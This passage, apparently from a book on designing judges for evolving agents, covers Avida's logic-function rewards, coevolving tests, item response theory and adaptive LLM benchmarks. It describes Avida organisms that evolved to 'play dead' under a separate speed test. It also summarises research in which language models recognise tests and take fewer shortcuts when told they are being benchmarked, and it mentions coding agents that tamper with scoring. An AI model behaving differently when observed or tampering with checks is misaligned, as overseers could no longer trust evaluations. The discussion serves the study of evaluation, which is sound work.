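where L is the length of its genome, E is the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring, and M is the product of its rewards. L appears because Avida gives longer genomes proportionally more processor time, which makes up for the extra copying. The original ancestor had 50 instructions, needed 189 steps to reproduce and earned no rewards, so its fitness was 50/189, or 0.26. Suppose a mutant of the same length performs NOT and needs ten extra steps to do it. Its fitness is (50/199) × 2, or 0.50, so the calculation pays for itself many times over. An organism that performs all nine functions has an M of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

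A reward takes effect only when the organism next divides. Parent and offspring then both run at the speed the parent has just earned. Ofria and Wilke explain that newborns might otherwise start so slowly that they never performed a task. If rewards took effect immediately, a mutant that performed tasks but never divided could use up the processor time and shut down replication in the population.

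Avida's judge consists of the automatic check and the researchers who set the rewards. It has two of the three kinds of isolation. The check uses only the organisms' inputs and outputs, not their internals, and the organisms cannot access the check itself because they can only pass it a number. The third kind is missing because the organisms are tested in the same environment where they copy themselves and compete, whereas Tryon's rats left their cages to run the maze.

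### Building EQU from simpler functions

EQU, short for "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit. It gives 1 where the bits match and 0 where they differ. Here is one way to compute it with five NANDs, using four-bit numbers to save space. A is 0011 and B is 0101.

| Step | Operation | Result | Function performed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | A NAND step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
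| 3 | B NAND step 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | step 4 NAND step 4 | 1001 | EQU |

In the second position, A has a 0 and B has a 1. Step 1 gives 1, because the two bits are not both 1. Step 2 combines A's 0 with that 1 and gives 1, while step 3 combines B's 1 with the result of step 1 and gives 0. Step 4 combines the 1 and the 0 and gives 1. Step 5 turns this into 0, which is correct because the original bits differ. In the last position both bits are 1, and the five steps give 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

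Each intermediate result is the correct output for one of the simpler functions. A lineage that assembled this program piece by piece could collect rewards for NAND, OR_N and XOR along the way. It would still need other instructions to read the numbers, store them and output the result. The shortest program for EQU that Avida's developers wrote has 19 instructions, and there are 26¹⁹, or about 10²⁷, possible sequences of that length.

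Avida's judge rewards easier functions in full and gives no credit for a nearly correct output. This all-or-nothing check may seem to go against Lamb's wish for fine-grained comparisons, but giving a point for each correct bit would favour a program that ignores its inputs over one that has nearly solved the problem. If the inputs are random, an output of all ones agrees with EQU in about half the positions, so it would score about 16 out of 32. XOR is only one operation away from EQU but would score zero, because its output is the exact opposite.

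### Taking the simpler rewards away

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much the rewards for easier functions matter. They started 50 populations with identical copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of which were blanks that did nothing. Each population ran for the equivalent of almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. With rewards for all nine functions, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU.

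The team then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. Every organism scored zero, so selection stalled, as Lamb had feared.

Rewarding simpler functions helped because the functions share parts. In one population the team examined closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35. Selection had therefore assembled and preserved most of the instructions needed for EQU before any organism could perform it. The final step in each successful population took one or two mutations.

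The team tested whether any particular step was essential by withdrawing the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time. They ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible conditions. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, and at least once under every condition. One condition removed the rewards for both functions that need four NANDs, so EQU could evolve without any reward at that level of difficulty.

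Lenski and colleagues describe 34% as only slightly less than the original 46%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it seems more likely that losing a step made success a little rarer. The family histories also show that no single step was essential. The immediate parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could perform four to eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one parent.

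The practical lesson for someone writing a challenge suite is to include many challenges of increasing difficulty, with some overlap in the skills they require. The suite doesn't need one perfect sequence, which helps because a judge usually can't know in advance what route evolution will take. The 23 populations reached EQU after 51 to 721 generations in which an offspring differed from its parent, and all 23 solutions were different.

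When the team disabled one instruction at a time, one of these solutions seemed to need only 17 instructions, two fewer than the best hand-written program. This count was too low because the program contained some duplicate parts, and disabling one copy had no visible effect. It was easy to misread how the program worked even with every instruction on record.

### Why a worse score was sometimes useful

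The route to EQU also included harmful mutations. In the population examined closely, EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change along the winning line. The change just before it had broken NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genome. When the team reversed the damaging mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, it could no longer do so.

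Among the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. In three of these, EQU depended on the harmful mutation. Keeping only the top scorers of each generation would probably have eliminated those three lineages. In Avida, an organism with a lower score runs more slowly but may still reproduce before a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

Mutations that produced EQU also tended to damage something else. Twenty of the 23 would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned no reward. The reward, a 32-fold increase in speed, was large enough to make up for the loss of a simpler function.

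### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues consider the objection that they made success too easy by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler, rewarded ones. They answer that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin claimed that complex organs develop from simpler structures that were already useful. An experiment without any useful intermediate stages would test a different claim, and when they ran one, the complex function evolved in none of the 50 runs.

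This is a good answer for biology, but it is less useful to someone who wants to breed intelligence, because nobody has a list for intelligence like the nine logic functions, with a known number of operations for each. The researchers didn't prescribe a route to EQU, but they knew that the rewarded functions were built from the same operation. Someone designing a judge to reward songs, puzzles and social games can only guess whether those tasks share parts in this way.

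The function names also describe little more than what the organisms did. An organism that earns the EQU reward has output the right 32 bits for two particular numbers. Such naming is close to the exact labelling that Tryon recommended. Researchers can test whether an organism can do EQU without deciding whether it is intelligent.

Carl Zimmer (2005) reported in *Discover* magazine on a later version of the experiment, in which Ofria limited the supply of numbers for each function, so that its reward shrank as more organisms used it. This time every population evolved EQU, about five times as fast as before. Ofria suspected that the limits had let several kinds of organism coexist, each specialising in different functions, and that this gave EQU more chances to appear. If he was right, how a judge shares out rewards can matter as much as which challenges it sets.

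### Organisms that stopped reproducing under test

In a different project, Ofria tried to stop his organisms from getting faster. He was studying how populations cope with high mutation rates and wanted to separate the advantage of performing tasks, which speeds up reproduction, from the advantage of being robust to harmful mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, includes the story. It is an anecdote with no published figures on how often the effect occurred, but Ofria had already told Zimmer much the same story in 2005.

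Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant in a separate test environment to measure how fast it reproduced. If the mutation was an improvement, the system killed the mutant. Otherwise it returned the mutant to the population. Ofria expected reproduction rates to stop rising, but they levelled off for a while and then started rising again.

The test environment had been giving every mutant the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main world were random. Some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test numbers. They looked dead in the test but reproduced faster than before in the main world. In Zimmer's version, the organisms instead stopped processing numbers during the test, which would also have hidden the improvement.

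Looking dead was a safe way to pass because the system killed only mutants that were too fast. It let through slow and broken ones, which mutation produces in large numbers. The test also could not easily distinguish a broken program from one that had merely stopped. The test environment that Ofria and Wilke describe runs an organism until it produces a viable offspring, and presumes it dead if a time limit expires first. The limit is necessary because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually reproduce.

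Killing the visibly faster mutants was enough to produce this behaviour, which requires no awareness, although Ofria joked to Zimmer that the organisms had decided "Let's play dead". In a hypothetical group of a thousand mutants, each has an improvement that makes it faster. The test detects the improvement in 999 of them, and the system kills them. The last one contains a comparison that halts copying when a certain number arrives, and that number is among the test inputs. The comparison could have arisen by accident. This mutant survives, and because it is faster in the main world, its descendants take over the grid.

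The organisms could do this because Ofria ran the test apart from the main world, which gave them two situations in which they could behave differently. The test correctly measured their speed during the test itself. They did not tamper with the scoring, as some coding agents do, or exploit a flaw in the formula like those that have spoiled scores for simulated bodies.

### Why random inputs were only a partial fix

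Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the main world, so organisms could no longer identify the test from its inputs. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose. Some organisms evolved to use the random inputs like a coin toss to determine whether they performed a rewarded task.

Suppose a new mutant performs the task with probability q. The system tests it once, and it passes if it doesn't perform the task, which happens with probability 1 − q. The system doesn't test its exact copies, because they have no new mutation, and they perform the task in a fraction q of their lives. If q = 1/2, half of such mutants pass, and their lineages then run faster about half the time.

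Testing each mutant more times would help. Ten tests with fresh inputs would let through only about one in a thousand mutants that perform the task half the time. But a mutant that performs it a tenth of the time would pass all ten tests with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. More testing would push the organisms towards smaller and rarer gains, but wouldn't eliminate those gains.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage. As it ran, the system eliminated any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. An organism could hide its speed from a separate test, but not from measurements of its reproduction in the main world. Comparing each organism with all its ancestors also prevented a lineage from having one slow generation and then speeding up again, which a comparison with only the parent would have allowed.

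This solution was possible because Avida can record every organism's whole life, and because an organism does no harm by revealing its speed in the main world. A judge often uses a separate test because watching agents in their normal world would be impractical or too dangerous. Ofria and Wilke say that the test environment works remarkably well in most circumstances, but they list differences from the main world that random inputs would not remove. For example, it doesn't reproduce the supply of limited resources properly, and it tests organisms without their neighbours.

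### Language models that recognise tests

Language models can also tell tests from real use, and newer ones are generally better at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify transcripts of both kinds. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The paper also cites a 2025 measurement by the AI company Anthropic, in which one model's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported only modest effects in one of its models. However, in a small, tentative experiment that November, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that telling a newer model it was in a benchmark reduced its rate of taking shortcuts from 34% to 7%. Ofria's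 organisms in Avida came to respond to particular numbers because his test killed the ones that didn't, so they could respond only to inputs that had already shaped their ancestors. Language models can recognise tests that played no part in their training, because they can draw on what they have learned about tests in general, including remembered benchmarks, typical formats and clues in the context. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on context.

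## Choosing challenges that tell agents apart

Avida's designers could rank their nine logic functions by difficulty before an experiment began. Most judges have no such ranking, and a challenge that separates the agents well at first may stop doing so within a few generations. This happened to Hillis while he was evolving sorting networks, and he worked around it by letting the challenges evolve too (*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, 1990).

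### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the items in two positions if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it still sorts four of the six possible orders, so a judge that tries only a few lists could easily miss the fault. Short networks are useful because they make programs faster and circuits simpler.

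People had cut the shortest known network for sorting 16 numbers from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote. He evolved populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. They all started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best human designs share, and the rest were random. A network's score was the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly, and only the better half of the population reproduced. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 numbers, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, lists would have tested each network completely, but Hillis used a random sample.

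The best network he got this way needed 65 comparisons, which only equalled the 1962 design. Once a fairly good network had spread, its descendants could hardly improve without getting worse first. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, nearly every viable network sorted most of the lists, so their scores were too similar to be much help in choosing between them.

Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and shared a spot on a grid with one network. It scored a point for every list that the network failed to sort, and high-scoring parasites reproduced. If many networks had the same fault, parasites that exposed it multiplied until the fault became a serious handicap. Earlier runs tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no sign of getting stuck even after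 tens of thousands. The best network had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

Hillis says that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he doesn't report how many runs he did or how much the results varied. The parasites both supplied harder tests and kept any single design from taking over, and his comparison can't show which effect mattered more.

A parasite rewarded for defeating its network does best when the network fails everything, but a challenge that every agent fails is as useless for ranking them as one that every agent passes. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *'Managed Challenge' Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification*, describe this problem, known as *disengagement*. One population gets so far ahead of the other that all the scores are equally bad or equally good, so selection can't favor any individual over another. *Learning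 lessons from the common cold* (2002) tries to prevent this by making parasites less virulent, and its results with sorting networks suggest that this can help.

### Counting distinctions

A judge can instead reward a challenge for the distinctions it makes, an idea that later researchers credit to Ficici and Pollack (2001), in *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning*. Each distinction has a direction, so "A beats B" and "B beats A" are different distinctions, and no single challenge can make both. Suppose four agents take five pass-fail challenges:

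| Agent | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 | Challenge 4 | Challenge 5 | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | 3 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| Distinctions made | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |

If k of n agents pass a challenge, each of those k does better than each of the n − k that fail. The challenge therefore makes

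k(n − k)

distinctions. All four agents pass challenge 1, which makes 4 × 0 = 0 and so reveals nothing about their order. Two agents pass challenge 2, which makes 2 × 2 = 4, and only B passes challenge 4, which makes 1 × 3 = 3. The number is largest when half the agents pass. Among 100 agents, a challenge that 50 of them pass makes 2,500 distinctions, and one that 99 of them pass makes 99.

The bottom row adds up to 15 distinctions, but many are repeats. For example, challenges 2 and 3 make the same four. Only eight are different, and challenges 2, 4 and 5 together make all eight. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, De Jong and Pollack call a set like this a *complete evaluation set*. Whenever any available challenge puts one agent above another, some challenge in the set does too.

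Such a set never has to be very large. Each of n agents can beat each of the other n − 1, so there are at most n(n − 1) distinctions to preserve, and the judge can keep one challenge for each and discard the rest. Lichodzijewski and Heywood (2007) state this limit in *Pareto-Coevolutionary Genetic Programming for Problem Decomposition in Multi-Class Classification*, while de Jong and Pollack use the slightly looser n². For four agents the limit is 12, but the table needs only three challenges because each makes several distinctions. For 50 agents the limit is 2,450, even if the judge could choose from billions of challenges. Finding the right ones is harder because a judge usually can't try them all, but de Jong and Pollack stress in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004) that progress towards a complete set can at least be measured.

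They also prove that a complete set can be as good as direct knowledge of the agents' abilities. The proof uses *Pareto dominance*, in which one agent dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The proof assumes that if one agent exceeds another in some hidden ability, at least one possible challenge shows it, and that no challenge favours an agent that exceeds the other in no ability.

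Suppose A does at least as well as B on every challenge in a complete set, but B is better in one hidden ability. By the condition, some possible challenge would put B ahead. Since the set is complete, one of its challenges must also put B ahead, which contradicts the assumption. The argument also works in the other direction, so one agent dominates another on the challenges exactly when it dominates in the hidden abilities.

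The condition is very demanding because it rules out both luck and challenges that reward something other than the abilities the judge cares about. Tryon's maze would probably fail it, because a rat could score better by being less afraid of the machinery. The theorem puts an upper limit on how many valid challenges a judge needs, but it doesn't show how to recognise one.

### A discarded challenge can become useful again

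A set of challenges that is complete for some agents may not be complete for others. Suppose the judge has kept challenges 2, 4 and 5, and a new agent, E, arrives that passes every challenge except 3. E passes all three of the kept challenges, so it seems to dominate both A, which fails challenge 4, and C. If E replaces them both, no agent left in the population can pass challenge 3, and the judge can't detect this. If the judge had used all five challenges, A and E would have passed four each, and neither would have dominated the other. For all five agents, the smallest complete set is challenges 2, 3, 4 and 5.

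De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, gives a similar example to show that keeping some older agents and tests in reserve doesn't solve the problem. He imagines storing them in layers, with the best agents in the first layer, the next best in the second and so on. For any number of layers, he constructs a series of newcomers that pushes out the first test and every agent that could pass it. His own archive has a stricter rule for what it may discard, so if one of its agents can pass a set of tests, the archive will always contain an agent that can.

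### How much one result reveals about ability

A judge may want to know how able an agent is, and not just which other agents it beats. Specialists in educational testing estimate ability with item response theory, in which an item is a single test question. In its two-parameter model, the probability that an agent passes a challenge is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability and b is the challenge's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is one half. The other parameter, a, is the challenge's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability.

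The *information* in a challenge is a measure of how precisely its result pins down θ:

information = a²P(1 − P)

The formula compares signal with noise. The signal is how fast P rises with ability, which is the slope of the curve, aP(1 − P). The noise is the chance variation in a single pass-or-fail result, which has a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives a²P(1 − P).

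For a given value of a, information is largest when P is one half, where it equals a²/4. With a = 1, information is 0.25 if the agent has a 50% chance of passing, 0.09 if the chance is 90%, and about 0.01 if it is 99%. Information from separate challenges adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires a total of 25, which the judge could reach with 100 challenges that the agent has a 50% chance of passing, or with about 2,500 that it has a 99% chance of passing.

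Discrimination (a) matters at least as much as difficulty, because the formula squares it. A challenge with a = 2 that the agent has a 90% chance of passing provides 0.36 units of information, while a challenge with a = 1 that the agent has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25.

The count of distinctions depends on difficulty in the same way, since k(n − k) = n²p(1 − p), where p = k/n is the fraction of agents that pass. But the count has no term corresponding to *a*, so a lucky pass counts the same as any other.

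### Why the widest spread is a poor target

A judge that kept whichever challenges separated the most pairs of agents would keep coin tosses. If 100 agents each toss a fair coin and heads counts as a pass, the toss separates 2,475 pairs on average, out of a possible 2,500. A second toss would produce an unrelated ranking. In item response theory, a coin toss has a discrimination of zero and provides no information. A judge that only counts separated pairs therefore needs to repeat its challenges and check that the ranking stays roughly the same.

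Counting also favours redundant challenges. In the table, challenges 2, 3 and 5 make the most distinctions, with four each. If the judge kept only these three, it would drop challenge 4, the only one that B passes and A fails, so A would seem to dominate B.

The judge can avoid this by dividing the credit for each distinction among the challenges that make it. Only challenge 4 puts B above A, so it gets a full point for that distinction. Challenges 2 and 3 both put A above B, so they get half a point each. The totals are 2.33 for challenge 5, 2 for challenge 4, and 1.83 each for challenges 2 and 3. The judge would now keep 5, 4 and either 2 or 3, which is a complete set.

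Different challenges can still be redundant. In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec arrange tests along axes. Each axis orders tests of one skill by difficulty, so an agent that passes a test also passes all the easier ones on that axis. In their example, a small version of Nim, players take sticks from piles. The first player has six effectively different strategies, and the second player's nine strategies serve as tests for them. Four of these tests, three on one axis and one on the other, preserve every comparison between the six strategies, so the other five are unnecessary. Easier and harder tests of the same skill can both be worth keeping, as Avida's graded rewards were, because they separate agents at different levels.

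Irrelevant skills are a harder problem. Repeating the test doesn't expose them, because they can produce very consistent scores, as the turning habits of Yoshioka's rats did. Dividing the credit could even make the problem worse, because an irrelevant challenge tends to make distinctions that no other challenge makes.

Bongard and Lipson found another reason a wide spread can be misleading. Their agents were candidate equations for a system whose workings were hidden, and a test was a set of starting values to try on that system. Their program looked for the test on which the agents' predictions differed most. Sometimes the predictions differed because all the agents were wrong, so they all scored badly once the true result was known. The researchers stored such tests in a "test bank" and reused each one when the best agent had come close to explaining it.

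### Four ways of scoring compared

Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, tested the method of dividing credit on a problem small enough that they could calculate every agent's true score. In their majority problem, an agent is a rule for updating a row of nine cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, every cell's new value depends on its current value and those of the two cells on either side. The goal is for every cell to end up with the value that was more common at the start. There are only 512 possible starting rows, so the researchers could test any rule on all of them.

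They evolved 100 rules against 64 starting rows and compared four scoring methods:

| Method | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Average score | A rule solves many rows, or a row defeats many rules |
| Weighted score | The same, with more credit for solving a row that few rules solve, or for defeating a strong rule |
| Average informativeness | 70% average score and 30% number of distinctions |
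| Weighted informativeness | The same mixture, with the credit for each distinction divided |

Weighted informativeness produced the best rules, and its scores correlated most closely with the true ones. It improved the rules about as fast per generation as testing every rule on all 512 rows, with only an eighth as many tests.

The paper's tiny p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Yo and de Jong did only ten runs with each method, and their significance tests treated each generation as a separate observation, although one generation closely resembles the next. They also chose the 70:30 mixture partly from pilot experiments. On a second problem, in which programs had to recognise whether a row contained an odd number of ones, weighted informativeness was again the best of the four, but ordinary evolution with the full set of tests beat them all. The researchers suspected that the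 settings they used for both populations did not suit programs and test rows equally well.

### Changing the weights changes the winner

After choosing its challenges, the judge has to combine the results. In the table of four agents, an equal-weight total puts A first with four passes. Suppose the judge considers challenge 4 especially important and gives it a weight of w, while the others count 1 each. A still has 4 points and B has 2 + w, so B wins if w is more than 2.

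The result also depends on how the judge treats duplicates. If it counts challenges 2 and 3 as one, A's total falls to 3, and B wins with any w above 1. Adding near-copies of a challenge therefore gives it more weight, which is easy to do by accident. If Lamb had written twenty logic puzzles and two songs and added up the results, his judge would have selected mostly for logic.

A dominates C, because it passes every challenge that C passes and challenge 5 as well. A judge can therefore rank A above C without choosing weights, since any positive weights would give the same order. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so a judge that uses dominance alone would keep both. It would also treat B and C as different kinds of agent. The equal-weight total, however, ranks B and C level, even though the only challenge they both pass is one that every agent passes.

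But dominance becomes rare as the number of challenges grows. Suppose two agents are equally good overall, and their scores on m challenges are unrelated and never tie. The chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (½)ᵐ. With two challenges this is one half, but with Lamb's seven categories it is 1/64, or less than 2%. In a small population, almost every creature would be undominated, including one that was slightly better than the rest at singing and very bad at everything else.

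De Jong and Pollack found in preliminary experiments that protecting every undominated agent could let the population get worse. They therefore wrote a program, DELPHI, in which a new agent can replace an old one only by dominating it. They tested it on agents that were lists of numbers, with the goal of raising every number. The hardest version had five numbers, each challenge tested only one of them, and 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another. DELPHI kept improving all five, while most of the alternatives specialised in some and neglected the rest. On an easier problem with two numbers, selection by average score also made progress, though less than DELPHI. These problems involve no luck and no irrelevant challenges, so they suit dominance much better than a test of animals or language models would.

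### Adaptive tests for language models

Item response theory estimates the weights from the data instead. If all agents take the same challenges, the two-parameter model ranks their estimated ability by the sum of the a values of the challenges each agent passes. The theory also makes it possible to give agents different challenges, as some computerised school tests do.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this with language models during their initial training. They first used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. On each benchmark, every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the unused question that gives the most information about a model at that level. A right answer usually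 leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

The team tested six models at 61 to 94 points in their training. To check validity, they asked how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that was meant to measure the same capability. They also measured how much the results jumped about from one training point to the next. With 50 questions per benchmark, the averages were:

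| Method | Error in predicted rank | Step-to-step variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in validity comes from scoring agents with an ability estimate instead of the percentage correct, and most of the reduction in noise comes from choosing the questions adaptively. The adaptive method's advantage in validity shrinks as tests get longer. With 500 questions, its error in rank was 8.3, compared with 9.1 for random questions scored by percentage.

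The adaptive method also picked fewer faulty questions. Random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, contained an average of 0.75 questions with a wrong answer marked as correct, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive tests. Such questions have low discrimination because strong models do no better on them than weak ones, so the program seldom picks them.

This filter can discard good questions, which matters for a judge with a broad scope. A question can also have low discrimination because it tests a real skill that is unrelated to the others, and a model with only one ability per agent can't distinguish such a question from a faulty one. In the table of four agents, challenge 4 would probably look like a bad question because the best agent overall fails it. Hofmann and colleagues limit the problem by fitting each benchmark separately, which worked better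 than the single scale they tried for all six.

The difficulty estimates also become outdated. The program gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models could answer. A much better model would soon reach those questions, and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the estimates regularly. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar system for models that have finished training. It takes its estimates from more than 3,000 models, and its developers checked how well the item response model fitted the data before relying on it. A judge of evolving programs would have to collect new data, because questions that are easy for language models could be hard for other kinds of agent.

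### One scale for different benchmarks

Lamb's parent rule works only if parent and offspring take the same challenges. A common scale could relax this requirement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one for language models by applying almost the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. Adding the same constant to every C and D would not change any prediction, so the team set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. They also set WinoGrande's slope to 1.

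The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, it predicts 38% and 63%. The same gap in capability is much easier to see when the benchmark's difficulty lies between the two models' capabilities.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and say they used one for simplicity. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. The scale also predicted the length of tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take people, better than most single benchmarks did.

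The prediction errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The scale is also imprecise at the top because few models score well on the newest benchmarks, and the researchers think it probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. A breeder who used a scale like this to compare generations would be most uncertain about the best agents, which matter most for selection.

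### Multiplying the qualities of a good test

A single overall score can also hide a decline in one dimension. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate how other models handled conversations with a model playing a person in distress. They rated nine dimensions from 1 to 10. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the rating for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the overall score fell by only 0.32. In a plain average of nine dimensions, a 2.44-point fall in one lowers the result by 0.27.

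The same team built a program that revises the test itself. It starts with seven of the nine dimensions, because the team had removed two that largely repeated the others. In each round, a language model proposes three changes, such as adding a dimension, dropping one or adding a practice scenario. The program gives each revised test a score:

F = discrimination × reliability × out-of-sample performance × independence

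All four factors run from 0 to 1. Discrimination is high when the test separates the models, reliability when repeated ratings agree, out-of-sample performance when the results carry over to held-out scenarios, and independence when the dimensions don't duplicate one another. The program keeps the best proposal only if it raises F, and stops after four rounds without an improvement.

When the factors are multiplied, a test can't make up for a complete failure on one with high marks on the others. A test with a reliability of zero and 0.9 on the other three factors averages 0.68, which is higher than the average for a test with 0.6 on all four. Their products are 0 and 0.13, so multiplying ranks the second test higher. A coin toss would fail on reliability, and a duplicate dimension would lower independence, so these two factors address two of the problems with spread.

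Over 11 rounds the test grew from seven dimensions to eleven, and its independence still rose from 0.32 to 0.43. The program repeatedly kept the dimension about withholding advice, because dropping it would have reduced discrimination and out-of-sample performance by more than it improved independence. The out-of-sample factor seems necessary, because when the team separately tried 31 extra dimensions, results on the scenarios used to choose them exaggerated their benefit about eightfold.

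The reliability factor is less reassuring because it compares repeated ratings by the same kind of judge. Huang and colleagues found that ratings from one judge model varied by about 0.1 from run to run, while ratings from different judge models varied by about 1.4. They did check the new dimensions with judge models from two other companies, and the rankings correlated at about 0.65.

None of the four factors measures relevance. A dimension that rated only the length of a reply could do well on all of them, since models probably differ in length consistently, in both old and new scenarios, and length may have little to do with the other dimensions. On real conversations between people, the team's ratings correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. The researchers reply that human raters agree with one another at only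 about 0.45, so human opinion can't serve as a firm standard. That is a good reason to distrust the human ratings, but it doesn't make the program's dimensions more valid.

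## Defining intelligence as a score over many environments

A judge could settle the question of relevance by defining intelligence as whatever its tests measure. This view is usually traced to Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test," but he called this a narrow definition and meant it as a starting point. He based it on the observations that people who repeat a test get about the same score and that a second test ranks them in roughly the same order as the first. He concluded that the tests had a "common factor", which he called intelligence.

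This makes his definition stricter than it sounds. He noted that a maze or a puzzle box measures some special ability as well as the common factor, and he refused to call either a test of intelligence until its correlations with other tests justified doing so. Tryon's maze score would have failed this requirement because it was unrelated to how rats performed outside mazes.

Boring also thought psychologists had chosen their words badly, and he would have preferred a technical term to "intelligence". The army tests gave the average American adult a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed many people. The figure meant only that scores on these tests stop rising around that age, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing.

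Without the requirement that tests agree, no test could be wrong under this definition. Lamb could write seven bad challenges and add up the scores, and the total would count as intelligence by definition.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In a more careful version, an agent is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything a judge might say. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tried to refute this with an imaginary machine. Its programmers store every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine can keep this up for the whole hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

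He gives a simpler example of the same mistake. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. A judge that saw only one board would credit Jones with a grandmaster's play.

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. So under his argument, a judge can still rank agents by performance, but a high score can't prove that an agent thinks.

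One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block also describes a version that stores one reply to each possible remark in a branching tree. If the judge can choose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the tree needs about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, stored replies, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A judge can exclude such agents by limiting their memory. A time limit would also stop a machine that searches the whole list at every turn, but it would do little against the tree, where each remark leads straight to the next branch.

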